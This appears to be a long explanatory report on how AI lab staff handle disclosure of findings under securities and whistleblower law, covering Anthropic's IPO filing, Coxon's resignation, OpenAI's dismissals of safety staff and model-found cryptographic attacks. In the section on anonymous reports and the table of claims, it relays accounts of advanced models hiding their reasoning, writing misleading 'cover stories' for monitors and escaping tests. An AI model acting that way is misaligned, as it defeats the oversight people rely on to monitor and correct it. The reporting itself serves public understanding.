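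Musk's most useful statement for investors was probably a post in late May about SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic. The deal was less durable than SpaceX had advertised, and the post was more accurate on this point than the prospectus, which left out details such as a guarantee of only 180 days of revenue. SpaceX later added the information, but should have included it from the start.

Google faced a similar problem in 2004, when Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's public offering. To satisfy the SEC, Google printed the whole interview in an amended prospectus. This made the company legally responsible for the statements and gave every buyer the same information.

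The SEC let SpaceX's offering continue, though it may have objected privately, since any correspondence with the company was not public at the time. Investors were also less able to sue, because SpaceX's bylaws restricted shareholder lawsuits and sent some disputes to arbitration. The SEC had decided in September 2025 that such arbitration clauses were compatible with federal securities law. Atkins has since asked his staff to prepare "considerable reforms" to the gun-jumping rules, which he called a "spider web". Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026), a law firm's summary of his speech, lists the rules among the challenges for companies considering an offering. OpenAI's staff may therefore face looser rules by the time the company goes public.

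### Fair disclosure after a listing

Once a company's shares trade publicly, the main concern is that some investors will hear important news before others. The SEC addresses this with Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD. Loeb's *SEC OKs Social Media for Company Announcements; Investors Must be Alerted* (2013) explains that when a company, or someone acting for it, gives important nonpublic information to brokers, investment advisers, funds, or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must publish the information at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company has until the later of 24 hours or the start of the next trading day in New York.

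The SEC first had to decide how this applied to social media after Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, announced on his personal Facebook page in July 2012 that customers had watched over a billion hours of video in a month. Netflix had not told investors to look there for news. The SEC (2013) took no action against Netflix or Hastings, but its report on the investigation explained that a company may announce news on social media if it has told investors beforehand which accounts to watch. Without such notice, an officer's personal page is unlikely to be enough, as Orrick's *SEC Approves Use of Social Media for Company Announcements* (2013) also notes. Tesla gave such notice about Musk's Twitter account later in 2013.

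These rules began to matter for Anthropic when it went public on November 19, 2026 (AFP, *‘We don’t want to die’*, 2026). The next day, Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his own website. Regulation FD probably did not apply to him, because it covers senior officials and employees who regularly deal with investors, and a research mathematician is normally neither. If Anthropic's chief executive had announced the proof first on a personal account, the company would have needed to show that investors knew to look there.

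An engineer whom Regulation FD does not cover still risks an insider trading charge if they trade while knowing about a finding that is not yet public and would move the share price.

### When a false claim becomes fraud

Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, a post is fraudulent only if it is false or misleading on a point that matters to a reasonable investor, the person who wrote it knew this or was reckless about it, and it was connected with buying or selling securities. Investors who sue must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The rule covers private companies too, since they also sell shares to investors and staff.

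Kevin Weil's false post about the Erdős problems could have mattered to someone investing in OpenAI. But he blamed a misunderstanding and deleted the post, which makes intent hard to prove. The case against him would be much stronger if he had known that the solutions came from old papers and had used the claim to sell shares.

In April 2025, US authorities charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a private shopping start-up called Nate, with defrauding investors by misstating its AI's success rate. He had raised more than $42 million while claiming that AI completed over 90% of purchases automatically. According to prosecutors, the true rate was effectively zero, and workers overseas were completing the orders by hand.

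A social media post alone can lead to a securities fraud suit. In 2018 the SEC sued Elon Musk for fraud after he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He and Tesla settled for $20 million each, and Tesla agreed to review in advance any of his posts that might contain important information. In 2023 a jury found Musk not liable to investors who sued him over the same tweets.

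Courts generally don't treat vague enthusiasm as fraud, because reasonable investors don't rely on it. An employee therefore takes less legal risk by writing that the next model is amazing than by writing that it scores 93% on a named test, even though readers can check the score more easily.

### Anthropic's filing as a statement about capability

Atkins noted in his speech that registration statements carry stricter liability than posts. Buyers can sue a company over an important false statement in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them. They can recover no more than the shares' offering price, but the total can still be large. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 825 million shares on its cover at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

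The first public version of Anthropic's IPO filing, on October 26, had 94 pages of risks, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that these included human extinction and the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlighted the risk that the company's views on safety would make it a political target. Neither headline was about posts by ordinary staff. The filing may well mention such posts, but that would mean little, since technology companies often include a general warning about social media.

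The filing was more informative about research speed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage on how AI was accelerating Anthropic's own work. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it admitted that this had already happened. Courts have held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if the risk has already materialized, which may be why Anthropic changed the wording.

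On November 10 Anthropic went further and said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research, "based on what we expect from future models". It said this did not rest on observations of current models. The policy allows this because either an expected or an observed doubling of progress counts. Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

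In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be true, though they appear to conflict, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. Someone who posted an unaltered screenshot of either could still mislead readers.

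Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the filing apparently came first.

Legal liability makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the determination, but it doesn't ensure that the company waited for strong evidence before making it. A company is more likely to be sued for hiding a risk than for warning about one that never arrives, so its lawyers have a reason to declare a threshold met early. This risk also appeals to some investors, who may want to own a company whose models are improving twice as fast.

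The statement would also be hard to disprove in court. It is mostly a forecast, and under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, an honest opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors would have to show that Anthropic did not believe the forecast or left out important facts about its basis. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for its assessment, but the company redacted them.

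### Whether share offerings keep staff quiet

Share offerings are one possible explanation for the reluctance to post that Yang reported among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Parekh, Anthropic was preparing an offering for much of 2026, and OpenAI had also filed for one by June and now expects to list in 2027. But Anthropic's staff announced some of their most striking findings while the company was preparing its offering.

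| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic staff announced | Stage of the offering |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Before the public filing |
| August 23 | A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | Before the public filing |
| Early November | AI is speeding up the company's research | After the filing, before the listing |
| November 20 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | One day after the listing |

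The four posts in the table show that there is no general ban on announcing findings. However, lawyers may have approved all four, and nobody can see the posts they blocked.

Some of the limits predate the offerings. De Kraker and Cunningham left in 2025. DeepMind's embargo also dates from 2025, long after its parent company went public in 2004. Concerns about competition and reputation are enough to explain those cases.

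In July, Anthropic was considering requiring all employees to sell their shares on schedules set in advance, according to 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, which relays a report by The Information. Companies normally use such plans for executives, because someone who set the date of a sale months earlier can't easily be accused of trading on new inside information. Anthropic reportedly wanted information to keep flowing freely among employees after it listed its shares. It had not made a final decision. A company can also let staff talk freely to each other while forbidding them to post on social media.

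A securities offering may affect what staff post more than how many posts they write. Sam McCandlish gave no figure in his November post on research speed, although METR had just published one. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that AI was accelerating its research, so his post added little new information. A securities lawyer would recommend staying that close to the prospectus, but McCandlish may also have left out the figure because it was uncertain.

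Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often known staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted about capabilities before and after June 2026. Such a comparison could help show whether the offerings led staff to post less. If they did, posting should have fallen at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at Google DeepMind, whose parent was already listed.

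## Warning the public about a danger

Confidentiality agreements and securities rules apply to alarming findings as well as favourable ones. An employee who thinks a finding shows a danger needs whistleblower protection, which legally protects people from retaliation when they report wrongdoing or danger through recognised channels. In the United States, a post on X almost never counts as a recognised channel.

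| Route | What protects the employee | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal hotline | California law, if the report concerns a catastrophic risk or a broken law | The company investigates itself and may do nothing |
| A regulator | California law, federal securities law, the EU's whistleblower directive | The public may never hear of it |
| An outside evaluator | Only the company's permission to talk | Dismissal, if the company decides that the employee shared too much |
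| The press | Very little in the US, and EU law in some cases | Dismissal or a lawsuit, if the company identifies the source |
| A public post | The same as for the press | The same, and the company knows at once who wrote it |

### The 2024 letter and California's law

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws cover reports of illegal acts and many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. The letter came a few weeks after a scandal over OpenAI's exit terms. According to The Information, departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company stood to lose equity they had already earned. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, and OpenAI has since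 removed the policy.

The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to ban criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by taking away equity
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

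The fourth commitment would have covered some posts on X. No US law requires AI companies to follow it, but California has adopted part of the second commitment.

California's SB 53 has protected some AI company staff since January 2026. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may then tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered job who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it.

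The list of recipients does not include journalists, outside evaluators or the public. It also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives incident reports. An employee who uses the office's public portal would be wise to write to the attorney general as well.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally inform their officers and directors of the reports every quarter. If a fired employee sues and shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. That standard is hard to meet and probably protects employees more than the ban on retaliation alone would.

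The act still covers few people, and only dangers that meet its narrow definition of catastrophic. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk is probably not covered. An older state law protects any employee in California who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager, but it doesn't apply if the danger breaks no law.

An employee may need to reveal trade secrets to make a report. Federal law gives them immunity if they reveal the secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

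Securities law helps if the company has misled investors, for example by describing safeguards that don't exist. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from contacting the SEC about this, and a tip that leads to penalties above $1 million can earn the employee 10% to 30% of the money collected. Since Anthropic went public, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also protected its staff who report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The act does not protect leaks to the press, as a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 after Boeing fired two auditors who had talked to a newspaper.

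### The European route and the federal bill

European law comes closer to a right to warn the public. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office had already opened an online tool in November 2025 through which people can report breaches anonymously. The directive also protects someone who goes public, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true and one of these conditions holds:

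- They reported the breach to an authority, which took no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases).
- They had reasonable grounds to think that the breach could be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.
- They had reasonable grounds to expect that an authority would do little or that reporting to it would lead to retaliation.

The directive applies to breaches of EU law rather than to dangers in general. It is also of limited use to most staff at the largest labs, who work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but if the company then fires them, they will normally have to rely on US law.

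Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. That would address the main complaint in the 2024 letter. But the bill covers only reports to managers, federal agencies and Congress, so it would not protect a post on X either.

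The bill does not appear to have become law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on October 29, 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They would have had less need for that promise if the law already prohibited such firings.

### What the companies promise

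AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Anthropic did, however, endorse SB 53 before it passed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers, asked AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, and one replied with a cease-and-desist letter.

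In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and staff can use a hotline anonymously. The Information reports that the company has since updated how it handles whistleblower complaints, after Anthropic took similar steps. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. Such a promise covers criticism but does not permit anyone to publish test results or internal documents.

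A hotline doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a warning. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. SB 53 might not have protected the employees, even though they turned out to be right, because a company lawyer could argue that poor monitoring of a test was not a specific danger of catastrophe.

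### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and announced it in a thread on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

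Nolan (2026) quotes Coxon's criticisms of OpenAI and Anthropic in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Coxon wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect any rival to behave worse. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

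*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported over 115 million views on September 9, and the count was over 150 million by the afternoon of September 10. By comparison, Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got about one million in two days.

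These numbers don't make Coxon more credible than Leike or Sharma. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the attention mostly to timing, since the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year. Lichtenberg also describes "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true.

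Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff must stay for six before their equity vests. He therefore gave up his shares shortly before a stock market listing, and said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This is a good answer to critics who call such warnings a sales pitch, at least in Anthropic's case. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, so he still had a financial stake in the industry.

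Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic replied in public. Evan Hubinger, head of its alignment science team (alignment means making AI behave as intended), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

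Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI, said he was writing in a personal capacity. He said that developers continue because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible competitors would otherwise win. He wrote that current methods can "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them, and that the plan, as far as there is one, is to have AIs align their successors. He works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make these outcomes less likely. Neither man appears to have lost his job over his reply.

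### Facts and beliefs in the thread

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the three men's warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". That is true of their central prediction, but readers can check some of the other kinds of statement they made.

| Statement | Kind | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon worked on pretraining at both companies | Fact | The companies |
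| AI developers believe AI could kill everyone | Fact about other people's beliefs | The developers, ideally in an anonymous survey |
| Executives sound more afraid in private | Fact from private conversations | Only people who were there |
| AIs broke out of tests and into real companies (Marks) | Fact | The AI companies and their victims, who have published accounts |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | Nobody, without an agreed standard |
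| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Forecast | Anyone, later, if "soon" had a date |

The second row caused the most confusion. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic hold this belief, and a third safety researcher there, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their replies are good evidence of what staff think but much weaker evidence that they are right.

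Hubinger's figure is close to one that was already public. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers cited by Nolan, the typical answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly called Hubinger's number a personal estimate rather than a company forecast or a measurement, and noted that many serious researchers give far lower ones.

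Some reports also confused the time frames. Axios wrote that all three researchers had warned AI "could destroy humans this decade", but Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk in the first four would be 1 − 0.9^0.4, or about 4%. Hubinger did not say the risk was evenly spread, so nobody can turn his estimate into one for 2030.

Coxon said the companies were not acting responsibly, but he told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. Someone who read only the thread could easily have thought he had witnessed negligence.

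*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) criticizes Coxon for offering neither proof nor a remedy. He shared no emails or screenshots, named no project to shut down, and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed no non-public information about the companies' practices.

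Krietzberg has a point in asking for documents, but publishing them could have put Coxon at legal risk. His confidentiality agreements presumably still bound him after he left, and US law would probably not have protected him if he had posted internal emails. SB 53 might not have covered him even if he had gone to the attorney general, because he worked on pretraining rather than risk management. The law thus encourages staff to take specific evidence to officials privately and keep their public warnings vague.

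The complaint about the missing remedy is fairer, because staff can propose a law without revealing secrets. Coxon mainly asked other lab researchers to consider whether to carry on or "call for different conditions", but did not say what those conditions should be. Marks at least linked to a July open letter that he had signed, in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow AI development. Forlini saw one advantage in Coxon's vagueness, since others may find it easier to speak up if they don't feel they have to prove everything.

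### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI told CBS News that the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

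On October 8 the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). OpenAI replied on X the next morning that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI didn't say what each person had done, so the individual reasons in the table come from the researchers.

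| Researcher | Reason, by the researchers' account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow policies that were still being written |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, later asked IT to remove the access, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |
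| Balesni | No specific reason made public | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Korbak's account of METR's role is based on a reason he said OpenAI gave him verbally, not in writing, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

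In a third version, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Constantin adds that the three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak's job was to help METR investigate, so he presumably means that he shared nothing he wasn't allowed to. Deleted messages could have supported either side, so the dispute is harder to settle without them.

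Both accounts could be true. Someone can break a rule on handling information while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against staff it finds inconvenient. To judge whether either happened here, an outsider would need the policies in force at the time, the messages, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff, none of which is public.

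SB 53 does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the people whom staff may tell about a danger, so Korbak could talk to METR only as far as OpenAI allowed. He and his colleagues might have a claim if they had also raised a catastrophic danger with their managers and OpenAI fired them for that, but they do not describe such a report in their letter. They do ask OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Any employee who deals with an evaluator should ask for written rules on this, including which apps they may use.

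Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It did not, and in November it named METR one of its four embedded assessors. The dismissed staff also feared that their coworkers would become afraid to speak, which is harder to measure because concerns that go unspoken leave no record. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by November 13 whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups.

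### Named posts and anonymous reports

Even if staff became more cautious in public, some still talked to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed such models could be safely released. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them.

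These claims are more specific than Coxon's, but they come without transcripts, failure rates or the names of the models. Readers cannot tell whether "impossible to contain" describes a model that escaped from every sandbox or one that escaped once. "Many employees" is just as vague. Two dozen people who agree to discuss safety with a reporter are not a random sample of the two companies' staff, and some of the sources worked at neither. The number of OpenAI employees who signed the July letter, 394 according to Korbak and colleagues, is a better measure of concern there, though they asked for slower development and did not claim that any model was unsafe to release.

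Neither company denied the central claim in its quoted reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. A company might have many reasons not to deny a report, but these replies would be odd if the story were baseless.

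A named post lets readers check the author. They can find out what Coxon worked on, how long he had been at Anthropic and what he stood to gain, and they can read his exact words. Nolan dated the thread to Monday and other reporters dated it to Tuesday, but X shows the time of every post, so anyone can check the date. Colleagues can also confirm or contradict a named author in public, as Hubinger and Marks did within a day. Readers can't check the private conversations the author describes.

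Readers of an anonymously sourced report have to trust that the reporter verified who the sources are and what they could have known. They can't tell whether the sources saw the tests or heard about them from the same colleague, or whether any of them had a grudge. But they also learn details that someone might be fired for posting under their own name. Anonymity doesn't fully protect sources. The three researchers OpenAI fired felt they had to deny leaking a story about its Astra model to The Information, and said they did not know who had.

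Readers can learn more by comparing the two kinds of source. Named sources support the claim that models hide their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had written in October that the most advanced models were becoming harder to monitor, and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the trend negative. This does not confirm the cover stories, and some of the same people may have talked to Mills. The claim that the models were impossible to contain has less support. The public record includes several escapes, but OpenAI and Anthropic said they had tightened their controls afterwards, and only test records could show whether the new controls work.

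## Deciding whether, when and how to announce a finding

Most findings about AI models involve no wrongdoing or reportable incident, and many employers are happy for staff to post about them. An employee who has permission still has to decide whether a post would do more good than harm, who to tell first, and what to write.

### The argument for sharing what models can do

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped set up METR, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that publishing what language models can and cannot do makes AI safer, even though it may also speed up AI development. He meant publishing test tasks, results, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in the design of AI agents when these are hard to separate from the results.

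Developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions, for example against theft. Even a cautious developer can go wrong by assuming a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments can't respond to dangerous abilities they don't know about. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent". He estimated that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from faster development, but called this a wild guess.

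Christiano agreed with the usual objection that such information helps competitors and brings in more investment, but he thought the effect was small. The people pushing hardest for progress already have a good sense of what models can do, and they are short of chips and trained researchers rather than enthusiasm. Policymakers and other outsiders learn much more from a published result than they do.

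He also argued that some of the lost time comes back, because improvements made early are no longer available later. For AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would give back half a day later. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. If each day lost now gives back *r* days later, and a later day is worth *v* times as much, the trade breaks even when

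*r* × *v* = 1.

Christiano's guesses of 0.5 for *r* and 2 for the relative value of a later day make the trade break even. He thought later days were worth even more for policy work, which would make the trade a good one. But he was open to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, and at 0.1 a later day would have to be worth ten of today's for the trade to break even.

This part of the argument has become weaker because it depended on companies spending billions on larger models and comparatively little on agents, which left easy improvements for later. In September 2026, OpenAI spent "millions of dollars" running agents on a single mathematics problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). With so much money going into agents, *r* is probably lower now. The point about outsiders is stronger, since only company staff can now use the most capable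 models.

OpenAI's work on that problem also shows how fast a rival can react. Its staff started on the day they heard a rumour about Anthropic's results, before anyone had posted anything. But OpenAI had already been training the model for several days. The rumour changed what OpenAI used the model for, but probably did little to speed up its development. A post that announces a result without the method is likely to have a similar effect.

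Christiano wrote mainly about the risk of AI escaping human control, so his estimate doesn't cover people who would use a finding to do harm. An attacker who reads that a model can break a certain kind of encryption learns where to look for a weakness. Whether a post is still a good idea depends on what defenders can do with the same news and whether they get it before attackers do.

### A finding that affected other people's security

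In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether, when and how to announce that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to check that a message or website is genuine, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

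Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the model found an unexploited symmetry in the lattice (a regular grid of points) that HAWK relies on, which halved the effective length of HAWK's keys. Breaking the smallest version had seemed to need about 2⁶⁴ steps and now needed about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. Larger keys were still impractical to break, but doubling key sizes to restore the lost security would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

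| Who learned of the attack | When |
|---|---|
| HAWK's designers | June 2026 |
| Academics whom Anthropic consulted about its findings | Before publication, no date given |
| US government and industry partners | Before publication, no date given |
| NIST's public mailing list | July 28, together with Anthropic's blog post |
| Readers of a cryptography preprint archive | August, after the authors submitted the paper on August 3 |

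Anthropic didn't name the partners. NIST, a government agency, may have received an advance copy, but Anthropic mentions only the mailing list. The preprint *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) reports that the attack recovers a key for the smallest version in a few hours on one server.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers helped verify the attack and that Anthropic thanked them. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the news becoming public, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post. The designers had already known about the attack for at least four weeks, so Qtonic Quantum warned readers not to mistake the 17 hours for the time they needed to evaluate it.

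Keeping the attack secret would probably not have protected anyone for long. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had worked on a similar attack with a colleague, told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that they had been only one small step short of it. Someone else could well have found that step after NIST made HAWK a standard and companies built it into their products.

HAWK was an easy case because nobody depended on it yet. If a model finds a flaw in software that people use, an early post exposes them to attack until a fix is ready. An employee should tell the software's maintainers and post nothing until the fix is out. Even a post saying only that a flaw exists could prompt an attacker with a similar model to look for it. Anthropic wrote that governments, academics and industry still need to work out how to handle an attack on encryption already in use.

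Anthropic's announcement also covered a second attack, on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its type. The full version scrambles data in 10 rounds, and the attack works on a version with 7. The attacker would need to get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted, which is impossible in practice. Anthropic stated near the top of the announcement that no software in use would have to change. Without that sentence, many readers would have thought that AI had broken the encryption that protects their bank accounts.

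The OECD's incident monitor listed the announcement as an incident or hazard in *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), although no production systems were compromised, according to its summary.

The model devised the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Staff who want to announce such a result on the day the model produces it have usually not checked it.

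### Gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

An announcement can also be badly timed because it takes attention from other people. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. On Saturday, July 19, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei posted that one of the company's models had achieved "a longstanding grand challenge in AI", according to the Australian technology newsletter The Sizzle. Three former medallists had graded the proofs for OpenAI. Google DeepMind announced its result on Monday, after Olympiad officials had graded it.

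Many people thought OpenAI had ignored the organisers' wishes, but the companies described different requests.

- Harmonic, another AI company that took part, wrote that the IMO Board had asked it and other leading companies to wait until July 28, as *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reported.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom Willison quoted, said the Board had originally asked all labs to wait for independent experts to verify the results and for the students to receive their acclaim. He said his company later got permission to publish.
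- Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had not been in touch with the IMO, apart from one organiser whom he told about the post beforehand. That organiser asked him to wait until the closing ceremony was over, and he said OpenAI did.

All three accounts could be true. OpenAI had not joined the companies whose models the IMO was officially grading, so the Board's request may never have reached it. The main factual dispute is whether Wei posted before the ceremony ended. Mikhail Samin, an X user, wrote that an Olympiad coordinator had told him Wei did, and that organisers found the post "rude" and "inappropriate". Mashable (2025) called this hearsay and could not confirm it.

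Even on Brown's account, OpenAI took attention from the students on the weekend of their ceremony. Google DeepMind had prepared to announce on July 28, but OpenAI's post prompted it to announce a week early. OpenAI gained a two-day lead over Google DeepMind but lost the chance to announce an officially graded score. Brown could have avoided most of the criticism by asking the organiser what the IMO had requested of other companies.

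IMO coordinators can officially judge whether a proof is correct, but they can't tell from the proof how many attempts it took or whether anybody helped. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A year later, a dispute about timing turned into one about credit. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can develop a "singularity", where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid.

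Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on these problems for about a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On August 15, 2026, they found that the Euler equations can produce a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

On September 1, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. They assigned a new internal model to all the problems that were still open. On September 5, it found a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can also produce a singularity under a smooth force. OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean and then contacted the two mathematicians.

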